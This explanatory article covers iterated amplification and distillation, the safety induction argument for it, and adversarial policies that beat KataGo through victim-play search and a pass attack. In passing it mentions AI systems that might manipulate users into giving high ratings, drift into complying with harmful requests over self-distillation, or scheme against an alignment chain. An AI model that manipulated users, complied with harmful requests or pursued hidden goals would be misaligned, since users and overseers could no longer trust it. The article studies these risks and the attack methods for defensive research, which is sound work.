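# What exploitable superhuman Go engines reveal about the safety of amplify-and-distill training

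## How does amplify-and-distill training produce a superhuman Go player?

Amplify-and-distill training builds a strong AI system from a weaker one by repeating two steps. In amplification, the model makes better decisions by spending more computation on each one, for instance by searching through the moves that might follow. In distillation, the model learns to make those better decisions without the extra computation. Each new round starts from the improved model. The best Go programs learn this way. They start from random play, with no human games to copy, and they have been stronger than any human since 2017.

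In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) described one of these programs as a proof of concept for a method of training safe AI, now known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Since 2022, however, researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies so crude that they lose to human amateurs. How much this should worry anyone who hopes to align AI with a similar loop depends on what the loop trains a program to do.

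### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, then takes all its stones off the board. Even a group of forty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left.

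Eyes protect a group from capture. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that the group encloses. An enemy stone played in a one-point eye has no liberties, so the move achieves nothing (and many rule sets forbid it) unless it fills the group's last liberty and captures the group. The opponent can therefore capture a group with only one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent can never fill both at once. When two opposing groups are locked together and neither has two eyes, each can survive only by capturing the other first, and a single liberty may decide which one does.

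Good players seldom play these fights out. They see that a group is dead and move on, often long before anyone could capture it, so most of the skill in judging a position is judging which groups will live.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Computer programs mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands, so a dead stone left inside the opponent's territory can prevent the opponent from scoring that territory. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game it would have won under human scoring.

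### One round of the loop

AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes its single neural network, which has two outputs. For any board position $s$, the policy output $p$ assigns a probability to every possible move, and the value output $v$ estimates who will win. In AlphaZero, the later and more general version, $v$ runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

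At the start both outputs are noise. The program plays against itself anyway, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of the search is a visit. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every fork the move $c$ with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses a version equivalent to this:

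$$\text{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\text{PUCT}} \cdot \frac{P(c)\,\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average of the value estimates that the search has collected so far beneath move $c$, from the point of view of the player choosing. With this term alone, every visit would go to the move that currently looks best. The second term directs the search towards moves with few visits. $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. $N(c)$ is the number of visits the move has had, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total for all the moves at that fork. A move with a high $P(c)$ and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks with every visit to it and grows slowly while other moves are visited. The constant $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ (1.1 in Wu's program) sets the balance between the two terms.

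When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the position and runs the network on it once. It includes the output of $v$ in the average $V$ of every move on the path back to the top, and uses the output of $p$ as the priors for the moves that come next. The search does not play the game out to see who wins, so unless a line reaches the end of the game, it relies on the value network's estimate of who will win.

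After 1,600 visits in AlphaGo Zero, or 800 in AlphaZero, the program picks its move with probabilities $\pi$ based on the visit counts. Counts are more reliable than the averages $V$, because a move can have a high average after two lucky visits but collects hundreds of visits only if it keeps looking good. The search is the amplification step, and Silver and colleagues call it a "policy improvement operator" because $\pi$ usually favours much stronger moves than the raw policy does.

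Distillation follows once the games are over. For each position the program has stored the search probabilities $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the loss that training minimises as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

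The first term pushes the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is smallest when $p$ equals $\pi$, so it trains the policy network to output immediately what the search needed hundreds of visits to compute. The third only keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ from growing too large. The updated network then plays the next games. Its better predictions make the search stronger, and the stronger search provides a new target for $p$.

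### A worked example

Suppose a position offers just two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Every position the search examines after A gets a value of 0 (an even game), and every position after B gets 0.4 (a 70% chance of winning). The search treats unvisited moves as worth 0, and $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ is 1.1.

The first few visits go to A because of its prior. At about the fifth visit, the search tries B and gets a value of 0.4. From then on, it returns to A only when A's bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. After 100 visits, A has 20 and B has 80, the reverse of their priors.

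| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before the search | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average value in the search | 0 | 0.4 |
| Visits out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Policy after full distillation | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Visits in the next round | 4 | 96 |

With $\pi$ at 0.2 and 0.8, the policy term of the loss is 1.33 for the old network and would be 0.50 for a network that matched the search exactly. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but if it went all the way, the same search in the next round would give B, which began as the minority option, 96 visits out of 100.

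This arithmetic does not test whether the figure of 0.4 is correct. If the value network had been wrong about B, the search would have shifted its visits just as strongly, and the policy would have followed. Only the first term of the loss can correct such an error, and only when games that go through B end in defeat. For that to happen, the program must find the refutation while playing as its own opponent.

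Silver and colleagues argue that search corrects such errors because MCTS averages over many of the neural network's evaluations, so its mistakes tend to cancel. Older chess programs instead carried the single most extreme evaluation up to the top of the search tree. The argument seems right when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. But if it overrates a whole family of related positions, averaging over them does not reduce the error.

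### Where the method came from

Two groups arrived at the loop independently in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named it expert iteration. A slow "expert", the tree search, finds good moves for a sample of positions, and a fast "apprentice", the neural network, learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the next expert. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of a board, and reported results for each half of a round. An apprentice trained on 400,000 moves from an ordinary tree search played about as well as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the same apprentice guided the search, the combination beat the ordinary search in 97% of games. Doubling the amount of ordinary search instead won only 56%.

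Anthony and colleagues also say that the speed of progress depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice can copy the expert. The loop stalls if the expert's search finds no better moves than the apprentice would choose alone, or if the apprentice network cannot learn what the search found.

After three days of amplify-and-distill training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. Without search, the same network rated 3,055 when it played the move it rated most probable. Silver and colleagues thus measured a gain of more than 2,000 points from search at the end of training, so distillation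 had not made search redundant.

During training, the program rediscovered much of what humans know about Go. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the work, recalls that it found the standard corner sequences people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which professionals now study. AlphaZero, published as a preprint in December 2017 and in *Science* in 2018, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In Go it won 60 out of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

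### KataGo

DeepMind never released these programs. Most of the research on beating superhuman Go programs concerns KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu built at the trading firm Jane Street. It follows AlphaZero's design but needs far less computation to train. Wu trained the 2019 version in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, and it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

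KataGo needs less compute than AlphaZero partly because its network is trained to predict more. AlphaZero's value network learns only from who won each game, which doesn't show which of some two hundred moves caused the loss. KataGo's network also predicts the final score, the eventual owner of every point on the board, and the opponent's next move. If the program lost because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows that the error was in that corner. When Wu removed the ownership and score targets in shorter test runs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Removing the target for the opponent's reply made it take 1.3 times as long. KataGo plays using its policy and value outputs, as AlphaZero does, and the extra predictions are mainly for training.

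KataGo also changes how the search explores unlikely moves. A move to which the policy gives almost no probability gets almost no visits, so its training target stays near zero and the policy never learns to give it a higher probability. AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the top of the tree to prevent this. In informal tests, Wu noticed that the noise often failed because a good but unlikely move would get one visit, receive a poor evaluation, and never be visited again. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to any such move after the search first visits it. With 600 visits in all, a move with a prior of 1% gets at least three or four. The program then subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out well.

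KataGo's development is unusually open, so anyone who wants to study or attack the program can pick a network from almost any stage of it. The networks and game records from its early private runs are free to download, and KataGo's account of those runs lists the strength of dozens of networks by day of training. Over the 157 days of the third run, the rating rose from −1,184 to 1,919 on the project's own Elo scale. A public run began on volunteers' computers in November 2020. By mid-November 2026 it had produced 106 million training games and 958 networks, according to KataGo's training site, and since August 2026 it has used transformers, the type of network behind language models.

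No professional has played a long match against KataGo under controlled conditions, so the best available figures for its strength relative to humans are estimates. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates the rating of the strongest network of 2022 on the scale of a website that rates professionals. The top human was rated 3,845 on that scale at the time.

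| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 4,500 | Over 600 points above the best player |

One estimate is that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, a small search by the program's standards. Its strength rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of visits. In the same set of estimates, increasing an older network's search from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo points, or just under 150 per doubling. KataGo's own rule of thumb is 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed.

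The estimates in the table depend on a long chain of inference. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. That record is the basis for assuming that ELF would win at least 90% of games against the best human, although 20–0 strictly supports only about 83%. Matches between programs then link ELF to KataGo. An error of a few hundred points would not be surprising, but it would hardly matter at 512 visits. A cruder check supports the bottom of the scale. On a public Go server, a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked alongside the top 100 players in Europe.

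### Average case, worst case and exploitability

All these ratings measure average-case performance, which is how a system does against the opponents or inputs it typically meets. Worst-case performance is how it does on the inputs that are worst for it. Elo cannot measure this because it reduces results against a pool of players to a single number, on the assumption that whoever beats a strong player would also beat the weaker ones. KataGo's developers vary the opponents in their rating games to avoid "rock-paper-scissors" effects, and they warn that the ratings may not carry over fully to other programs, since KataGo plays nearly all the games against earlier versions of itself.

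Game theory has a measure for the worst case. The exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ (here the program's whole way of playing) is the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against it than against perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - u^{*}$$

Here $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $u^{*}$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, $u^{*}$ is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A tournament against opponents who choose at random would not reveal this, because the player breaks even against them.

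In Go, if the players draw lots for colours and komi rules out ties, $u^{*}$ is also 0 and exploitability runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would mean finding a maximum over every possible way of playing a game with about $10^{172}$ positions. Exact calculation is feasible only for much smaller games. But Wang and colleagues note that any particular opponent gives a lower bound. If it wins a fraction $w$ of its games, exploitability is at least $2w - 1$. A 90% win rate therefore means exploitability is at least 0.8, however badly that opponent plays against everyone else.

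There were reasons to expect programs like KataGo to have low exploitability. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy with zero exploitability. Anthony and colleagues thought that search also helped, because considering several replies to each move should keep a program from tailoring its play to one opponent. Their evidence, that training in Hex went smoothly and produced stronger players than a rival method, concerns only the average case. Testing the worst case requires an opponent whose only aim is to beat one particular program.

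## What is meant by the claim that each step preserves safety?

The rules of Go determine who won, but there is no comparable way to determine which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. People's judgements on such a question may be far from the best possible, and learning from results means waiting about ten years for each one. IDA, Christiano's proposal for training AI on questions like this, keeps AlphaGo Zero's loop but puts a person in charge of amplification. The argument for its safety is that if the first model is safe, and neither amplification nor distillation ever makes a safe system unsafe, then the last model is also safe, however capable it is.

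"Safe" is used narrowly here to describe a model that tries to do what its user wants, which is Christiano's goal. Such a model can still make honest mistakes. For example, a model is safe in this sense if it underestimates the cost of a tram line because it lacks data, but not if it distorts the estimate to steer the user towards a particular design.

### One round of IDA

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call the person $H$ and the model $X$, and write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the model. With the transit question, one round goes like this:

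1. $H$ splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each.
2. A separate copy of $X$ answers each of these. $H$ can wait for one answer before deciding what to ask next.
3. $H$ reads the answers and decides which design is better. This involves value judgements, for instance about how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth.
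4. $X$ trains on the result. Given only the original question, it learns to produce $H$'s final answer directly.

The first three steps are amplification and the last is distillation. The helpers are better in the next round, so $H$ can give them larger pieces of the problem.

According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, a person who cannot secure a large computer network alone must still be able to divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person must also be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

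At the start $X$ answers at random, so $H$ in effect works alone and $X$ learns to do what $H$ can do unaided. Suppose that from then on $H$ always consults ten copies of $X$, and that distillation loses nothing. After the second round, $X$ matches a team of 11 people, made up of $H$ and ten assistants. After the third, each assistant matches 11 people, so the total is 111. After ten rounds $X$ matches about 1.1 billion people, although only one person ever took part. Real training would fall short of this, but this growth is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they hope to approximate "an exponentially large team of copies of H".

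### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Most reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a reward. Christiano argues in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that nobody knows where to get a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero suggests another way to view training. Its loop repeatedly applies a procedure for improving a policy until the policy stops changing. If someone could find a procedure that also keeps the policy aligned, the same loop should produce a policy that is both powerful and aligned.

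| | AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | One neural network with policy and value outputs | Question-answering model $X$ |
| Amplification | Tree search guided by the network | A person who consults copies of $X$ |
| Target for distillation | The search's move probabilities and the result of the game | The person's final answer |
| Standard of success | The rules of Go | The person's judgement |

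Christiano's description wrongly gives AlphaGo Zero's amplification scheme as MCTS plus a rollout to see who wins. A rollout is a fast, random game from the current position to the end, which earlier Go programs used to evaluate positions. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), states that the program does not use rollouts. It relies on the value output of its single neural network instead.

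The analogy still holds after this correction, but it is a little less reassuring. A rollout ends in a position that the rules can score, so it would bring some outside information into every search. A value estimate comes from the same network that amplification is meant to improve, and the results of finished games usually correct it only later, a check that IDA in general lacks.

Christiano also does not propose to use AlphaGo Zero's amplification step for alignment. More search is harmless in Go because winning is what the designers want. Christiano writes that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A simple goal is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a strong search will find ways to achieve the goal that people don't want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises the satisfaction users report, which might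 learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Christiano's hope rests on a different kind of amplification, in which the model "thinks longer" by being called many times on the same problem. If a policy starts out close enough to aligned, and in some sense wants to be aligned, longer thought may make it both smarter and more aligned. Christiano presented this as a conditional claim about a method that did not yet exist. Designing an amplification step that preserves alignment seemed to Christiano a tractable research problem. In an estimate from earlier in 2017, which a reader quotes below the post, Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce safe, state-of-the-art agents of one broad type at "perhaps as high as 50%".

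### The argument as an induction

Write $X_0$ for the first model and $X_n$ for the model after $n$ rounds, so that

$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big)$$

The claim that safety survives the loop is then a proof by induction. This is the form of argument that shows a whole row of dominoes will fall by showing that the first one falls and that each one knocks over the next. It has a starting premise, an amplification premise and a distillation premise:

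- The first model, $X_0$, is safe.
- If $X_n$ is safe, then $\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ is safe.
- If $\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ is safe, then $X_{n+1}$ is safe.

It follows that $X_n$ is safe for every $n$. The argument is valid, so any doubt has to be about its premises. When Christiano proposed it in 2017, he called it plausible but warned that nobody had formalised it and that doing so completely might not be possible.

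The starting premise is the easiest to accept because the first model with any real ability only imitates a person on tasks the person can do. This should keep its behaviour within the range of human behaviour.

The case for the amplification premise is similar. Each helper handles its small task as a human assistant would, and a person decides what to ask and how to use the answers. But a group can have properties that none of its members has, and bureaucracies full of well-meaning officials do sometimes behave badly. If a billion ordinary reasoners add up to a brilliant one, the brilliance must come from the way they work together, and it isn't obvious why harmful behavior couldn't arise the same way.

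The distillation premise seems the weakest. A reader commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* calls making this step safe the hardest challenge of the approach. Training shapes a model's answers to the questions it sees, but doesn't determine how it reaches them. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model may solve a task in a completely different way from the person's decomposition, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient, but for safety it looks more like a disadvantage. The reason to trust the amplified system was that a person directed its steps, and distillation keeps only the answers those steps produced.

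Researchers could restrict distillation to methods they have reason to trust, but the resulting models would probably be weaker than models other developers train without such limits. Another comment below the post gives only a 10% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned general-purpose agent this way in at most five times as long as an unrestricted one, though this is one person's guess from before today's language models. Researchers have since begun to test the distillation premise directly. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report models that at first refuse harmful requests but increasingly comply over repeated rounds of self-distillation, although the cues used in training are harmless.

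Plans to hand alignment research to AI agents now rely on an induction of the same form. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a chain that begins with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing another objective. Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The paper argues that the chain can fail even if no agent sabotages anything. People are systematically bad at judging some of the research involved, so they miss errors, and agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors.

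They add a condition that also applies to IDA. If Agent 1 is going to help assess Agent 2, someone must show both that Agent 1 is not scheming and that people will be able to judge its research well enough to reach a sound verdict on Agent 2. Each step must therefore preserve more than good intentions. In IDA, a helper that means well but is confidently wrong counts as safe by Christiano's definition, yet it is still a poor teacher for the next model.

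### Safe on typical inputs or safe on every input

The word "safe" in these premises can mean two things. On an average-case reading, a model is safe if it rarely gives an unsafe answer to questions from some typical range $D$:

$$\Pr_{q \sim D}\big[X(q)\ \text{is unsafe}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

On a worst-case reading, $X(q)$ must be safe for every possible question $q$. A model that gives an unsafe answer to one in a million typical questions meets the average-case standard with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ but fails the worst-case standard. The difference matters a great deal if someone searches for a question that the model answers unsafely, or if a single unsafe answer can do irreversible damage.

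The induction needs the same meaning in every premise. Unfortunately, the amplification and distillation premises are easiest to believe on different readings.

Training and testing show how a model does on samples from $D$, so good results support the distillation premise on the average-case reading. They can't establish it for every input, because nobody can test them all. The amplification premise is easier to support if the helpers are safe on every question, because then it doesn't matter what $H$ asks them. If they are safe only on typical questions, the premise can fail, because $H$'s subquestions need not be typical.

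If $H$ asks $k$ subquestions, and no question is more than $c$ times as common among them as it is in $D$, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is at most $k\,c\,\varepsilon$. With ten subquestions, $c = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this rough bound is 5%, or fifty times the rate for a single question drawn from $D$. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that $D$ must be broad enough to cover every subquestion that comes up along the way, and say that in realistic applications the system's designer would have to ensure this.

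The induction fails if someone defends distillation with test scores and amplification on the grounds that a team of unfailingly safe helpers is safe, even if both points are true. The test scores show that the new model is safe on typical questions, but the next round of amplification requires a model that is safe on all questions.

Using the worst-case reading throughout would make the argument valid, but then even its starting premise is doubtful. People can also fail on some inputs, such as threats, tricks and persuasive but unsound arguments, and a model that closely imitates a person will probably inherit these weaknesses. In 2018, Christiano described possible methods for making distillation safe in the worst case, but also named the difficulty of worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing techniques might be impossible.

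### How small losses add up

On the average-case reading the premises will hold only approximately, and the losses can accumulate. Suppose each step preserves 99% of the reliability it starts with. Ten rounds contain 20 steps, ten of amplification and ten of distillation, and

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$$

A model that began perfectly reliable would end up reliable on about 82% of questions.

This figure depends on some strong assumptions. Every step loses the same share, each loss falls on questions that were still safe, and no later step repairs the damage. Other assumptions, no less plausible, give very different results:

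| What happens | Share of questions still safe |
|---|---|
| Each step spoils 1% of the questions that are still safe | 82% after 20 steps |
| Each step spoils 1% of the safe questions and repairs half of the unsafe ones | 98% after 20 steps |
| The same 1% of questions is unsafe at every step | 99% after 20 steps |
| Every answer depends on ten subanswers, each 99% reliable at first, and one bad subanswer ruins it | Under 0.01% after three rounds |

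Christiano hopes for roughly this kind of repair when he suggests that longer thought could make a model more aligned. He has also raised the danger of the collapse in the bottom row, where reliability falls to 90% after one round and 37% after two, even if distillation copies the amplified system perfectly. But the calculation treats errors as independent, and independent errors are relatively easy to reduce. If three helpers answer the same question and the majority answer is used, an independent error rate of 1% drops to about 0.03%.

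Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. If they all fail on the same questions, a vote among them won't correct the failures. A permanent blind spot of this kind gives the highest figure in the table, because the failures stay at 1% and the average stays at 99% at every step. On the worst-case reading, however, the model is unsafe the whole time. A high average doesn't protect against an opponent who can steer the conversation into that 1%.

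### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems whose answers a computer can check. In one, the model receives a permutation of up to 64 items, a rule that sends each item to a position, and must compute where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications. The other four are evaluating a chain of definitions, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

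A short program took the place of the person. To find where an item lands after 16 applications, it queries a copy of the model for the item's position after 8, then for where an item at that position lands after 8 more. Only the most basic questions, such as where a single application sends an item, are guaranteed a correct answer. A second network learns to imitate the program's subquestions and how it combines the answers, and this network then generates the training data for $X$. Each task therefore needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program, while ordinary supervised learning, which trains on the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples.

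The loop learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning and with about twice the computation per question. Training could have failed to make progress, because the model learns from targets that its own copies help to produce. According to OpenAI's announcement, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas IDA has to build one from scratch. The experiments show that IDA can do this, at least when somebody knows how to split the problem.

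They also contain a small example of compounding errors. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system, in turn, was slightly less accurate on problems one level deeper than the model was on the current level, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the model were right about 8 applications 99% of the time and its errors were independent. The amplified system would then be right about 16 applications 98% of the time, and another level would reduce this to 96% for 32 applications, before any loss from distillation. More practice at each level can keep such losses small, and the researchers made the problems harder only once the model correctly predicted at least 85% of its training answers.

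The experiments did not test whether the loop preserves safety. No people took part, and a wrong answer about a permutation is not evidence about whether a model is trying to help. Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often, which avoids much of the trouble with unusual subquestions. They measured accuracy on randomly generated problems and did not search for problems that a trained model would reliably get wrong.

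## How were the superhuman engines beaten?

In 2022, researchers from MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation FAR AI trained a small program just to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) first reported an attack that gets KataGo to pass too early. The revised paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, added a cyclic attack, which captures a ring-shaped group of stones. The pass attack wins 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo without search, which plays like a weak professional. The cyclic attack wins 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human.

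The main target in both cases was a 2022 network called Latest, the strongest network with a reliable rating at the time.

### What the attacker may do

The adversary plays as an ordinary opponent, placing stones or passing. It cannot tamper with what KataGo sees, which most earlier attacks on systems trained by reinforcement learning did. Its one advantage is a copy of KataGo to practise on. It can run the copy's network on any position and read the outputs but not the weights, an arrangement known as gray-box access. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are free to download, so the researchers gave the adversary slightly less access than they could have.

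The researchers also assumed that the victim's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn from its losses. This helps the attacker a great deal, since a human champion who lost twice in the same way would presumably play differently the third time. The assumption is still realistic, because developers usually release models with fixed weights.

Wang and colleagues tracked the compute used to train the adversary as well as its win rate, and looked for evidence that it was bad at Go in general. Winning alone did not make an attack successful, because someone could also beat Latest by training KataGo for longer, which would not reveal a hidden weakness.

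The attack was far from certain to work. In 2020, Gleave and others had found adversarial policies against simulated robots, but those robots performed well below human level. KataGo's exploitability might have been low. Even if a winning strategy existed, finding it might have taken too much compute, since KataGo had not discovered it in more than 50 million training games against itself.

### Training against a frozen opponent

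The adversary trains in much the same way as KataGo, except that it plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. This method is called victim-play. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The search also has to change, because ordinary MCTS uses one network to choose moves for both sides, so the adversary would be planning against a copy of itself. In the researchers' version, adversarial MCTS, the search chooses the adversary's moves with the usual PUCT rule. At positions where KataGo is to move, it samples a move from KataGo's policy network. The averages $V$ then include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, the kind its own value network has trained on.

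A made-up position shows how much this matters. Suppose the adversary can choose between a quiet move worth −0.2 and a crude trap. One reply to the trap wins the game for KataGo, and every other reply loses it. In an ordinary search the simulated opponent soon settles on the winning reply, so the trap's average falls towards −1 and the search rejects it. But if KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of only 5%, adversarial MCTS values the trap at

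$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$$

and plays it. Against a competent human this would be a terrible move. Self-play has trouble finding such traps because a program that overlooks the refutation as a defender also has no reason to set the trap as an attacker.

There are three main variants of the search, which differ in how faithfully they model the victim:

| Variant | How it predicts KataGo's reply | Cost |
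|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Samples from KataGo's policy network | One network evaluation per visit |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages the policy over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does by default | Up to eight times as much to simulate KataGo |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns | Multiplied by KataGo's own number of visits |

The variants that use less compute underestimate KataGo's strength when it searches, because they model it as playing from its policy network alone. A-MCTS-R removes this error but soon needs too much compute to be practical. If the adversary has 200 visits and the victim 64, A-MCTS-R needs about 6,500 network evaluations per move. The researchers included it mainly to see how much a perfect model of the victim would help.

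The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying the victim's weights would have broken the gray-box rule, and the researchers also hoped that a random start would lead to odd strategies instead of a slightly stronger KataGo. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in Latest, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much compute.

A random player loses every game to a strong one, which gives it little to learn from. KataGo's extra training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, help because they provide information even in a lost game. The adversary also trained on a curriculum that began with older, weaker KataGo networks. For the pass attack, the first opponent was a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the curriculum moved to a later network whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

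### The pass attack

In the resulting strategy, the adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then scatters a few stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo appears far ahead and passes without capturing them. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary wins because it scores its corner, while the empty points around its stray stones touch both colours and count for neither player.

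In its best form this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. Its training took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the estimated computation behind Latest. (The first version of the paper gives 0.3%, a figure based on training steps.)

KataGo badly misjudged these games. In a sample of 250, its Latest network passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, Latest always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. In the games it lost, it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points. We know a neural network can judge these positions accurately because the adversary's own small network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the true figure was 98.8%.

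Exploiting some of the weakness takes hardly any learning. The researchers wrote a few simple scripts, and one that plays random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to a script that plays random legal moves anywhere and passes only when that would win. But against Latest, the scripts won mostly through White's komi bonus and almost never as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned something the scripts lacked.

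### Was it only a scoring rule?

Many Go players were unimpressed, because two humans would agree that the adversary's stray stones in the final position were dead, remove them, and give KataGo an overwhelming victory. They thought KataGo was right to pass and had lost only on a technicality that matters to no human player. Some suspected that KataGo had learned different rules from those used to score the games, or had been running in a mode that makes it follow human etiquette by passing at the end.

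The researchers seem to be right about the rules. KataGo's training varies the rules from game to game and gives them to the network as an input, so it can learn to play under each set. The evaluation used the most common set in that training, a modified form of Tromp-Taylor. Wu estimated that this set made up a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 20% counting nearly identical variants. The modification removes dead stones before scoring only in areas that the opponent could never break into even if the owner kept passing. KataGo's areas in these games were not that secure. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more readily for human opponents.

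So KataGo was losing under rules it had trained on. Its value output had those rules as an input and still predicted the wrong winner, which is an error whatever humans think of the rules.

A more practical objection is that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search, and even a small search usually reveals what happens if both sides pass. The critics have the stronger argument here, and the revised paper supports it. The first version reported that the adversary won 54% of games against Latest at 64 visits, a level it described as near-superhuman. For the second version, the researchers repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, and the same adversary won only 15.3% of games at 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, it won 87.8% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. FAR AI's *Pass attack* therefore puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits, well short of superhuman strength.

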